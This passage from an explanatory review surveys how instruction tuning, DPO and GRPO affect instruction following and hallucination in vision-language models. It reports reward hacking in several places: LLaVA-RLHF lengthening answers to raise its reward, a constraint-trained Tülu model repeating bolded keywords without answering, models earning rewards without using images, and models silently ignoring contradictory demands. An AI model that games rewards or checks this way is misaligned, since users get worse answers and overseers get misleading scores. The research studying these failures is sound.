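| Llama 2, LLaVA's examples | 49.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 2, with FOVIT added | 59.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1, LLaVA's examples | 66.9 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1, with FOVIT added | 67.4 | 49.0 |

Shiono and colleagues describe the models trained only on LLaVA's data as having high recall and low F1, meaning that they give the right label but surround it with other words. Llama 3.1 fits this description. Adding the format examples barely changed its recall, so most of its gain in F1 must come from leaving out extra words.

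It describes Llama 2 poorly. Choosing between two labels at random would give a recall of about 50%, and the tuned model reached 49.9%. The tuned model may have done well with natural labels and badly with the others, but either way it often failed to produce the label the instruction called for. The format examples seem to have helped it with the task as well as the form of the answer.

The training instructions, such as writing in lowercase, differ from the test instructions, such as calling a good film "foo". The test therefore gives better evidence of transfer than one from the same pipeline would.

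Shiono and colleagues acknowledge that some of the generated examples contradict their photographs, and that agreement with a label is a narrow measure of instruction following. It doesn't cover other behaviour that tuning may weaken, such as refusing harmful requests. The test is also text-only, so it doesn't directly show how well a model follows instructions about a picture.

### Why this does not contradict LLaVA's gain

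LLaVA's score rose by more than 60 points when Liu and colleagues added instruction examples to its training. Shiono and colleagues trained on the same examples and found a decline. Both results can hold for one model, because the comparisons have different starting points and test different things:

| | LLaVA's ablation | Shiono and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Vision-language model trained only on captions | Backbone LLM before the addition of images |
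| Test | Open questions about photographs | Text classification with prescribed labels |
| Basis of the score | GPT-4's rating of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail | Overlap with the exact label |
| Effect of tuning | Large gain | Decline |

LLaVA's caption stage leaves the backbone unchanged, so the caption-trained model and the original backbone behave identically on prompts without an image. The effect of instruction tuning depends on the kind of request. The model starts out bad at answering questions about pictures, so tuning can improve this a lot. But it already follows text instructions well, and tuning can weaken that ability.

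Even before instruction tuning, some of the backbone's ability to follow instructions can carry over to images. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, which introduced LLaVA-1.5, gives an example from a model that had completed only the caption stage. Asked the colour of a man's shirt, the model answered in a full sentence, but when the question ended with an instruction to use a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." One example can't show how often this works, but it suggests that a model with a low score on open questions may still follow some instructions about images.

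The scoring rules also conflict. LLaVA's judge scores answers partly on detail, so a full sentence can help, but the same sentence loses points in the classification test. A user might want either kind of answer, and a model that follows instructions should be able to give both.

### Terse answers and the "alignment tax"

LLaVA's examples taught Llama 2 to say too much, but academic datasets can cause the opposite problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Visual Instruction Tuning with Polite Flamingo*, point out that InstructBLIP and Multimodal-GPT, two models trained on the short answers in such datasets, came last in a ranking based on user ratings. They call the cost of adding vision to a language model the "multi-modal alignment tax" and define it as

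tax = ∑ᵢ [ Pᵢ(backbone LLM) − Pᵢ(vision-language model) ]

where Pᵢ is performance on task i. If a model loses 10 points on one task and gains 10 on another, the tax is zero, so the separate differences are more informative than the sum.

Visual instruction tuning can make a model follow instructions less well even when the backbone is frozen. InstructBLIP trained only its connector, but the connector's vectors enter the backbone along with the question and can change how it answers. A frozen backbone should keep its original behaviour on prompts without images, but its answers about images can still become too short.

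Chen and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the short answers before training:

1. They take well-written answers and spoil them, for example by having a language model shorten them or by deleting words at random.
2. They train a vision-language model, Polite Flamingo, to restore the original answer from the image, the instruction and the spoiled version. This takes 255,000 examples.
3. They run Polite Flamingo on the answers in 37 existing datasets. For a question about who wrote a book, "L. frank baum" becomes "The Wonderful Wizard of Oz was written by L. Frank Baum".
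4. They filter out faulty rewrites, including those with invented content, which reduces 1.17 million examples to 0.97 million.

A reward model trained on human preferences gave the original short answers an average score of −2.42 and the rewritten ones −0.50. Chen and colleagues then trained one model on the rewritten answers and another on the originals. The model trained on the originals was very slightly more accurate on visual questions (0.293 against 0.287 on familiar datasets, and 0.373 against 0.372 on new ones), but the reward model scored its answers much lower. Short training answers therefore seem to harm the style of a model's answers without making them less accurate.

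Chen and colleagues call this quality "politeness", and it differs from instruction adherence. "The sentiment of the movie review is positive" is a polite answer, but it failed Shiono and colleagues' test. Rewriting every answer as a full sentence changes the model's default style but doesn't teach the model when to depart from it.

### Stating the format

LLaVA-1.5's developers kept the short answers and changed the questions. They had noticed that InstructBLIP, asked whether the photograph of the man ironing was unusual and to "explain in detail", replied only "yes". They give two reasons:

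- Prompts such as "Q: … A: …" don't indicate what kind of answer to give, so the model learns to be brief everywhere.
- InstructBLIP's backbone is frozen, which leaves the much smaller Q-Former to control the length of the answer through the image vectors.

To fix this, they added "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to questions with short answers and trained the backbone too. They also added an instruction to multiple-choice questions to reply with a letter. The model can then learn to answer briefly when the prompt asks for it.

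An ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model separates the effect of the prompt from that of the short-answer data:

| Training data | MME (yes-or-no questions) | MM-Vet (free-form answers) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's examples | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| With short-answer questions added | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| With the format prompt as well | 1323.8 | 26.3 |

The prompt raised the MME score by 127 points but lowered the MM-Vet score by 1.4. It clearly helped the model give short answers on request, but the ablation provides no evidence that it kept longer answers from getting worse.

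The finished model could follow some format instructions that its training had not covered. Some questions in VizWiz, the collection of questions from blind people, can't be answered from the photograph. When the prompt told the model to respond "Unanswerable" in such cases, it did so for 67.8% of them, up from 11.1%. These figures don't measure how often the model also gave this response to questions it could have answered. In another example, the model put the details of a driving licence into the requested JSON format (a standard layout for structured data) but got some of them wrong.

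Some of InstructBLIP's training instructions already included words such as "briefly". Chen and colleagues say these words didn't affect InstructBLIP's answers because most of its training answers were short. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 70% of LLaVA-1.5's training examples come from datasets of short answers, captions and box coordinates, and it can still write a paragraph when asked. LLaVA-1.5 also made the prompts more consistent and the backbone trainable, and either change could account for the difference.

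Shiono and colleagues also did not test whether LLaVA-1.5's full data mix causes the decline they measured. They used LLaVA-1.5's architecture but trained on the original LLaVA examples, which lack format prompts. Their remedy resembles one that LLaVA-1.5's developers had adopted two years earlier.

### Forgetting text

A model may also follow instructions badly because it has lost the knowledge or skill that the task requires. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *WINGS*, call such losses "text-only forgetting". They compared the language model Qwen1.5-7B with a vision-language model built from it in the usual way, and found lower scores on 12 of 16 text-only datasets. Their own model, WINGS, uses the same backbone and image encoder:

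| Text-only test | Qwen1.5 alone | After ordinary visual tuning | WINGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.9 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 71.1 | 57.7 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.8 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 37.5 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 60.0 | 55.9 | 54.3 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 45.6 | 51.7 | 49.6 |

Zhang and colleagues link the losses to a change in attention. For a prompt with an image in the middle, they add up the attention that each layer gives to the text before the image, and do the same for the text after it. This produces two curves across the layers. If ρ is the correlation between the curves, then

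attention shift = 1 − ρ

averaged over many prompts. Two curves that rise and fall together, with ρ = 0.9, give a shift of 0.1. If they tend to move in opposite directions, with ρ = −0.5, the shift is 1.5. Across more than 100 models, a larger shift went with worse text-only performance.

This correlation doesn't establish that the shift causes the losses. Zhang and colleagues measure the shift on prompts that contain an image, while the losses appear on prompts without one. Heavy changes to the backbone could produce both the shift and the losses.

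The remedy adds two small attention modules to each layer, one for image vectors and one for text. A router uses the main attention weights to set how much each module contributes. The visual modules and the connector train first. The text modules join in the second stage, when the backbone also starts to change in small steps.

WINGS recovers most of the loss on MMLU and RACE-High but little of it on GSM8K, and it does worse than ordinary tuning on ARC-Easy. On the visual benchmark MMBench, it scores 70.5, against 70.9 for ordinary tuning. Part of the benefit may come from the low learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate by itself preserved text skills but hurt performance on visual questions. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole backbone, had a similar effect. With a different image encoder, it kept Qwen's MMLU score at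 59.7, compared with 50.8 for full tuning, but lowered MMBench from 66.1 to 62.8.

A simpler remedy is to keep text-only examples in the training data. LLaVA-1.5's mix includes about 40,000 ShareGPT conversations, or 6% of the total. Adding them raised the MM-Vet score slightly, from 30.7 to 31.1. The model also seems to have learned from them to reply in the user's language, even though all its visual instructions were in English. Users expect this without having to ask, so it slightly improves alignment with their intent.

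But 6% was not enough to prevent forgetting. Zhang and colleagues tuned their comparison models on the same instruction data as LLaVA-1.5, and Qwen still lost almost 10 points on MMLU. Vicuna fell only from 51.2 to 51.1 on MMLU, though it lost 5.5 points on RACE-High. Vicuna had learned to follow instructions from ShareGPT conversations, so the text examples may have suited it better than Qwen.

The 16 tests show that visual tuning can damage a backbone's knowledge, but none of them measures whether a model obeys a length limit or a format. This damage overlaps only partly with the decline that Shiono and colleagues found.

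### Someone else's writing style

Vicuna's smaller drop on MMLU would also fit an explanation in *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (Jing, Fei and Lu, 2025). They argue that training examples in an unfamiliar style force the backbone to change its writing style, which may damage its other abilities. The work dates from 2023, so it concerns models of that time.

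In one of their examples, the training answer says that an image "showcases" a kite-flying event, while the backbone would have written "depicts". Suppose the backbone gives "depicts" a probability of 0.6 and "showcases" 0.05 (both numbers are invented). The loss for that word is 0.51 if the example contains "depicts" and 3.00 if it contains "showcases". Training on "showcases" changes the model more, although the user would learn the same thing from either word.

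Jing and colleagues had each backbone rewrite LLaVA's visual conversations in its own words, without changing the meaning, and then review the result. Four people compared samples of the rewritten answers with the backbone's usual writing and with the original data. More than 90% of their votes went to the rewritten answers as closer to the backbone's style.

Training on the rewritten data improved the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on all 12 visual benchmarks. Its score on LLaVA's 60-question test, for instance, rose from 63.4 to 67.5. To check whether rewriting helped simply by making the answers better, the team also trained each model on answers rewritten by the other model's backbone. LLaVA-1.5 then scored 63.8 on that test, almost the same as with the original data. This is fairly good evidence that the match in style matters, although many differences on other benchmarks are under a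 point.

The effect on text skills was much smaller. On MT-Bench, a test of text conversations in which GPT-4 rates the answers, LLaVA-1.5 went from 5.98 to 6.04 and Qwen-VL from 4.89 to 5.01. Jing and colleagues do not compare these scores with those of the backbones before visual tuning, so they can't tell how much of any decline comes from the style of the data. The remedy, rewriting and review, took about 20 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, twice as long as the tuning itself.

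Matching the backbone's style might not solve the format problem either. If none of the rewritten questions includes a format request, the model is still not trained to follow one.

### Open models from 2025 and 2026

Shiono and colleagues measured the decline using a 2023 dataset and backbones released in 2023 and 2024. Current open models may not have lost as much, since their developers already use versions of some of these remedies. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, for example, are both fine-tuned partly on text-only examples and then trained with reinforcement learning.

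These changes make a smaller decline plausible but don't show that it happened. The instruction-following scores described earlier don't show it either, because none of them compares a recent model with its original backbone.

A direct check would be to give the same text instructions to a finished vision-language model and to the language model it started from. The results are harder to interpret for recent models such as Qwen3-VL. Its backbone goes through long multimodal pre-training before instruction tuning, so either stage could cause a difference.

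Instruction tuning can still improve one ability while weakening another in recent systems. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that TikTok built to moderate video and live streams using sound, images and text. Its last training stage, which includes instruction tuning, raised its score on questions about audio from 34.2 to 71.0, but also raised its error rate in multilingual speech recognition from 29.3 to 34.9. An extra training task, in which the model continued a transcript from the preceding audio, reduced that error rate only to 33.9. This loss is in perception, so it doesn't show that the model follows instructions less well, but a developer who tested only question answering would have missed it.

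## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

Preference training and reinforcement learning add feedback on answers a model has already written, which imitating example answers does not provide. A person, another model or a program judges the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, tested whether removing bad instruction examples could give LLaVA the same benefit. They used a reward model to discard 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples and fine-tuned on the rest. Scores on LLaVA-Bench, which uses open-ended requests, were between 81.2 and 81.8, compared with 81.0 for the full set, and scores on three other tests hardly changed. Sun and colleagues suggest that filtering fails because the model still gets no negative feedback on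 its own hallucinations. They acknowledge that their reward model may also have been too weak to pick out the best examples, which would explain the result equally well.

### A reward model that reads captions

Sun and colleagues also built LLaVA-RLHF, which they call the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first improved the example answers by adding about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 new prompts, and crowdworkers chose the better answer in each pair, at a total cost of $3,000. Under guidelines that put honesty first, workers were to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only when the two tied on that count.

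The rest of the procedure follows InstructGPT, with the image as an additional input. But the reward model was also a fine-tuned vision-language model, and it sometimes missed hallucinations. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it facts about the image as text, usually five COCO captions, to check answers against. They also penalized long answers, and wrong choices on questions with a known correct option.

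| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's examples | 81.0 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
| Improved examples | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Improved examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Improved examples, then reinforcement learning with facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions that Sun and colleagues designed to make LLaVA hallucinate. GPT-4 rates the answers, and a higher score means fewer false claims.

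Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the LLaVA-Bench score by seven points but did not reduce hallucinations. According to Sun and colleagues, the model had learned to give longer answers because they earned a higher reward. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward but not the quality it is meant to measure. The version with facts improved on both tests, though the penalty on length may explain part of the improvement.

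The paper's abstract claims a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench. More than half of the score's rise from 1.3 to 2.1 came from the improved examples, before any reinforcement learning. On LLaVA-Bench, reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain.

In one published example, a photograph shows a riderless parked motorcycle, and the question asks for the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and the model with only supervised training answered that it was a man. LLaVA-RLHF replied that the motorcycle was parked and that the image didn't show the rider's gender. This is a much better response to a false premise, although it doesn't explicitly say that there is no rider, and it ends with an unrequested warning about judging people by appearance.

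The other answer is less convincing, though Sun and colleagues present it as an example of a more helpful one. Asked where a photograph was taken, LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and cited a large sign with the airport's name. The reference answer is only that the photograph shows an airport in Houston, based on a slogan welcoming people to the city. Houston has two large airports, so the extra detail looks like a guess.

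### Feedback in words

A vote shows which answer is better but not why. In *DRESS*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain its judgments of answers from a model of the same name. GPT-4 read captions and object boxes, as it had when generating LLaVA's training data, and judged the model's answers to 33,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. It gave each answer a score from 1 to 4, a critique of five to seven words, and a suggestion for improvement.

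Chen and colleagues call their method conditional reinforcement learning, but its loss is close to that of supervised fine-tuning:

loss = −ln p(answer | image, question, score, critique, earlier turns)

The model learns to reproduce its own good and bad answers, each preceded by its score and critique, so it can learn what distinguishes a bad answer from an excellent one. In use, the developers start every response with the label for an excellent answer, and the model writes the rest. Because some training examples contain several rounds of suggestions and revisions, the model also learns to use feedback during a conversation.

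On LLaVA-style questions, GPT-4 gave the model an average score of 70.05 before the feedback stage and 74.42 after it. When the feedback included scores but no critiques, the average was 71.59, so the critiques appear to matter. GPT-4 both provided the feedback and graded the test, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement a person would notice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that feedback did not improve the model's basic visual ability. Its accuracy rating on LLaVA-Bench was 20.12, slightly below InstructBLIP's 21.00.

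A test of harmful requests shows that the effect of preference training depends heavily on what the judges look for. DRESS scored 88.56 for safety, LLaVA 38.20 and LLaVA-RLHF only 20.00. The crowdworkers for LLaVA-RLHF had judged hallucinations and helpfulness, and these scores show no sign that the benefit extended to safety. DRESS had an advantage because its training included 4,764 examples from the same collection as the test.

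### Learning directly from pairs

Judgements about images remain scarce. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) attributes this to the expense of having raters compare the text with the picture, and notes that very few good multimodal reward models are public. It proposes a hybrid reward that depends less on any single reward model.

*MM-RLHF* (2025) takes the more expensive approach of collecting a new dataset of detailed human annotations. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this dataset outperforms several models with about 72 billion parameters on tests of reward models. The project also released a test drawn from the same dataset, on which its reward model should have an advantage. During training, the reward model calculates a margin for each pair of answers, so that a clear preference can count differently from a slight one. The paper reports significant improvements from combining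 this method with the dataset.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that He and colleagues used for their visual constraints, has the loss

loss(θ) = −E[ ln σ( β · ln( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · ln( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

- x is the instruction together with its image or video, y_w is the better answer, and y_l is the worse one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and θ stands for its parameters.
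- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- σ turns the difference into a probability, as before.
- β sets how strongly the loss holds the model near the frozen copy.
- E is the average over all pairs.

This has the same form as the loss for InstructGPT's reward model. The reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since the start of preference training.

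At the start both ratios are 1, the difference is 0, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the better answer twice as likely and the worse one half as likely. The difference is then 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. But because the loss depends only on the difference, it can also fall when the model becomes less likely to give the better answer. If the better answer became half as likely and the worse one a quarter as likely, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.66.

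### Video instructions

In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) applied DPO to instructions about short videos. One instruction asks for a narrative from the perspective of a cyclist who meets animals on a gravel path. The narrative must be in lowercase and end with a sentence that follows a given pattern.

The training set has 540 instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote the better answers, which then went through automatic checks and manual revision. An open model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, wrote two worse answers for each instruction: one without seeing the constraints, and one by editing the better answer to break a single constraint, changing as little else as possible so that the error was clear.

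The table shows percentages before and after DPO.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | MiniCPM-o-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VCIFBench, individual constraints met | 74.9 → 78.6 | 74.0 → 77.9 |
| VCIFBench, instructions met in full | 27.1 → 33.0 | 29.4 → 36.9 |
| MM-IFEval, overall | 68.2 → 69.8 | 58.0 → 60.1 |

The first two rows differ so much because most instructions contain four to seven constraints. If a model had an independent 75% chance of meeting each of five constraints, it would meet all five only 24% of the time.

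The VCIFBench gains amount to 18 and 23 more instructions followed successfully out of 306, on a test from the same pipeline as the training data. MM-IFEval scores rose by about two points, but MiniCPM's score on that benchmark's most image-dependent questions fell from 31 to 29. Qwen3-VL-8B's MM-IFEval score before training is almost ten points higher in this study than in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, so only changes within one study are comparable.

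Xu and colleagues do not report a run trained only on the better answers, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.2's writing rather than from the contrast between better and worse answers. In a study of images, He and colleagues made that comparison and found that pairs helped more than the better answers alone, so the worse answers probably contribute to Xu and colleagues' gain too.

### A reward from a program

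A reward model can misjudge an answer's length or format even when these are easy to check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer directly (*Visual-RFT++*, 2026).

Developers often combine such rewards with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, needs a critic, which is an extra model that estimates what reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model write a group of G answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

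Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, std is the standard deviation, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, usually with a limit on how much the probabilities can change in one step.

Suppose a user asks for a description of a street in exactly three sentences, in lowercase, with the word "bicycle" in it. The model writes four answers, and the reward is the share of the three constraints that each one meets:

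| Answer | Constraints met | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +0.33 | +1.41 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Training reinforces A and discourages D, which gives the model information that imitation doesn't. B and C have no direct effect, even if they broke different constraints. If all four answers had met two constraints, the model would learn nothing from this prompt.

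None of these checks uses the picture, so A earns full marks even if there is no bicycle in the street.

### Training on checkable constraints

Xiao and colleagues used GRPO in much this way. They trained on 13,547 samples in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each, and used a program to check every constraint. The model wrote four answers per prompt, and each answer's reward was the share of constraints it met. Their objective, unlike InstructGPT's, had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, although they used a very low learning rate.

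| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.73 → 89.31 | 64.64 → 87.55 |
| MM-IFEval, constraints on the text | 61.28 → 65.02 | 51.57 → 55.92 |
| MM-IFEval, questions about the image | 51 → 52 | 34 → 33 |
| MIA-Bench | 84.86 → 86.46 | 82.11 → 84.55 |
| IFEval (text only) | 83.92 → 86.69 | 72.64 → 78.93 |
| Average of nine general visual tests | 66.83 → 67.16 | 63.65 → 63.44 |

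The gains are much larger on their own test than on the others. That test and the training set come from the same pipeline and use the same list of constraint types. The main pipeline also keeps a sample only if a vision-language model has produced an answer that meets all the sample's constraints. This removes contradictory demands, but probably many of the hardest ones too.

The smaller gains elsewhere are still useful evidence of transfer, but they almost entirely concern the form of the text. MM-IFEval has only 100 questions about the image, and each model's score on these changed by one question.

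Xiao and colleagues' table shows that four of InternVL's five science and mathematics scores fell, as did both document scores, and that the overall average fell by 0.21 points. These results contradict their claim that the model also improved on science and document tests. No score fell by more than 1.5 points, so general ability seems to have stayed about the same.

Even Qwen's small general gain may not mean better reasoning. Xiao and colleagues note that a scoring program sometimes marks a correct answer wrong because it can't find the answer in the text. They included training examples about number formats and box coordinates for this reason, so the model's answers may just have become easier to grade.

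Another part of the test uses pictures of text containing a request, such as to classify a review, while the user asks only for a transcription. In the printed examples, both models carried out the request in the picture before training and transcribed it afterwards. This matters for intent alignment because words in an image are not necessarily instructions from the user. But this part of the test doesn't show that the models learned to weigh the two requests, because the correct response is always a transcription and a model could do well by learning to copy any text it sees.

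### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Results from text models are a reason for caution about high scores on familiar constraints. The IFEval benchmark has only 25 types of constraint, and developers often build training data around them. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 other types. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints.

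Part of the gap may just reflect difficulty, since one IFBench constraint requires two statements for every question, which is harder than writing in capitals. A cleaner experiment kept the constraints the same and changed their numbers. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test, so some of what they learned was tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

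Pyatkin and colleagues then applied GRPO to a version of Tülu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, using IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The skill transfers to constraints outside the training set, but the model still fails on them more than half of the time.

They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, starting from the same supervised model:

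| Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |

GRPO is better on both tests, but its lead is much smaller on unfamiliar constraints. It also has a practical advantage because it can learn from any prompt where the model's answers differ in quality. DPO needs a good answer in each pair, and the five models that wrote the answers rarely met all the constraints in a hard prompt. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five.

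These results apply to MM-IFEval-Pro only by analogy. Its constraints include word limits, required keywords and valid JSON, which are similar to IFEval's, so the gain on IFEval is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar constraints. A stronger test would use types of constraint left out of training, as IFBench does.

### Do checkable constraints stand in for intent?

*VISA* (2026) also uses the share of constraints met as its reward, and describes this as aligning reinforcement learning with multimodal instruction following. That description is reasonable for explicit constraints, the second level of adherence. The reward covers the first level only when a program can check the task itself, and it mostly leaves out what the user wants but doesn't say.

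Pyatkin and colleagues found that a model can learn to satisfy the checks at the expense of the rest of the prompt. In one example, the prompt is a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, with requirements for certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold, and the printed output never addresses the shop's prices.

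This example is extreme, but the problem also appears in averages. After constraint training, the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 graded answers to the constraint tests without considering the constraints, it rated the answers from before the training higher. That comparison is a little unfair, since a constraint can make the best possible answer worse, but the user presumably also wanted the question answered.

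Pyatkin and colleagues remedied this by adding a reward model, which judges the whole answer. An answer that met at least some constraints gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, with IFEval at 86.1. They describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, fell to 30, losing about three quarters of the earlier gain. The shorter training run of 1,100 steps may explain part of that drop.

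Images give a model another way to earn the reward without serving the user, because it can sometimes reach the right answer without using them. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with verifiable rewards but no visual information, then tested them with images. These models achieved about half the gain from ordinary training at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion, so most of the larger model's gain evidently didn't require training on images. Long training with real images could even make answers depend less on the images while benchmark scores stayed high. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) also argues that a reward for the final answer carries little information about whether the reasoning used visual evidence.

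Ye and colleagues' solution is to choose tasks that the model can learn but can't answer correctly without the image. With the standard GRPO algorithm and a simple reward for correctness and format, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding a target in crowded scenes rose from 0.425 to 0.875, even though the test scenes were denser than any in training. A checkable reward can therefore teach a model to use the image, provided that the model can't earn the reward without it.

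A check for whether a model notices that a request contradicts itself is harder to write. Xu and colleagues wrote 100 video instructions whose demands can't all be met. One is to name the visible ingredients of a dish while making every substantive noun phrase refer to a person or a utensil. Ten models produced 1,000 responses, and only 60 pointed out the conflict. Most of the well-formed responses that Xu and colleagues inspected met a convenient part of the instruction and ignored the rest.

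Someone who made such a request by mistake would probably want to be told. If the reward is the share of constraints met, a reply that asks for clarification could earn almost nothing, while one that meets two of three constraints without mentioning the problem earns 0.67. Such rewards would do little to correct the behaviour Xu and colleagues found, although they do not show that such rewards caused it.

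Many requests, including about three quarters of the prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model, state no such constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people use have no easily verifiable answer, and that their own constraints can seem contrived. For example, a request for a caption that will make a friend laugh is clear, but no program can check whether the friend will laugh.

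## When does doing what the instruction says fail to serve the user?

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a brown cat on a sofa and asks, "What colour is the dog?" The answer "Brown" fits the wording of the question but wrongly implies that there is a dog in the picture. A better answer is "There is no dog in the picture, but there is a brown cat on the sofa." A user who mistook the cat for a dog still learns the colour, and one who uploaded the wrong photograph learns of the mistake. The answer "Brown" is riskiest for a blind user, who can't check the picture.

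Following an instruction can fail to serve the user when the question assumes something untrue. Visual instruction tuning can make a model worse at detecting these false premises, because nearly every question in its training data has an answer in the image.

### Questions that always have an answer

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's questions from lists of the objects in each image, so a training question about a dog's colour almost always came with a picture of a dog. The model could learn to answer with a colour without first checking that the picture contained a dog.

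The loss gives a rough measure of how little training rewards that check. Let q be the share of colour questions in the training data whose object is missing. A model that never checks can do no better than give "there isn't one" the probability q every time. Its average loss on the choice between rejecting the question and naming a colour is

loss without checking = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

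A model that always checks correctly can bring this to zero, so the formula gives the maximum reward for checking during training. That maximum is zero if no object is ever missing, 0.056 if one question in 100 has a missing object, and 0.69, about 12 times as much, if half the questions do. This is a simplification, because a model also has to find a dog that is in the image to get its colour right.

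Early results fit this account. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA was 50% accurate on all three versions of the test. A model that answered "yes" to everything would also score 50% on a balanced test. Vision-FLAN's developers saw a similar bias towards "yes" when they added many of GPT-4's examples.

### Training on misleading instructions

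In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this by changing the examples. Like the separate team behind LLaVA, they used a text-only GPT-4 to write their data. Their dataset, LRV-Instruction, has 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task. For most images, GPT-4 received the captions and positions of about 21 regions, and it had to keep its answers under 30 words.

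Some of the instructions are deliberately misleading, in three ways:

- They mention an object, activity or attribute that is not in the image.
- They give a real object the wrong attributes, such as the wrong colour of clothing.
- They change a fact. A question about a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan, for example, asks about influenza cases in France.

For the first two kinds, GPT-4 also explained why the instruction didn't fit the image, and this explanation became the example answer. For the third, the answer was "No" followed by the correct fact.

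The team then retrained the 7-billion-parameter mPLUG-Owl, replacing LLaVA's examples in its fine-tuning data with LRV-Instruction. GPT-4 rated the accuracy of the model's answers on a test set from the same pipeline, using a scale from 0 to 10. The last two rows of the table give the share of correct answers on MME's yes-or-no questions.

| Test | Original mPLUG-Owl | With LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
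| Objects that are not there | 4.20 | 8.90 |
| Real objects with wrong attributes | 2.46 | 6.50 |
| Changed facts | 2.57 | 6.25 |
| MME, correct answer is "yes" | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MME, correct answer is "no" | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The MME results are the better evidence because other researchers wrote that test. Accuracy rose most on questions whose answer is "no", but it also rose on those whose answer is "yes", so the model did not simply learn to say "no". Liu, Lin and colleagues credit the gain on "yes" questions to the greater variety of tasks in their data. The new data differed from the old in several ways, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the false premises.

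*Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024), a later study of hallucination, also names the misleading instructions as a key reason the dataset works, because they teach models to answer "No". But models can learn to answer "No" too often. When the team varied the mix of instructions, accuracy on the accurate ones was 0.95 with twice as many accurate as misleading examples, 0.92 with equal numbers, 0.87 with twice as many misleading ones, and 0.10 with only misleading ones. Accuracy on misleading instructions rose with their share, and the team found an equal mix best overall.

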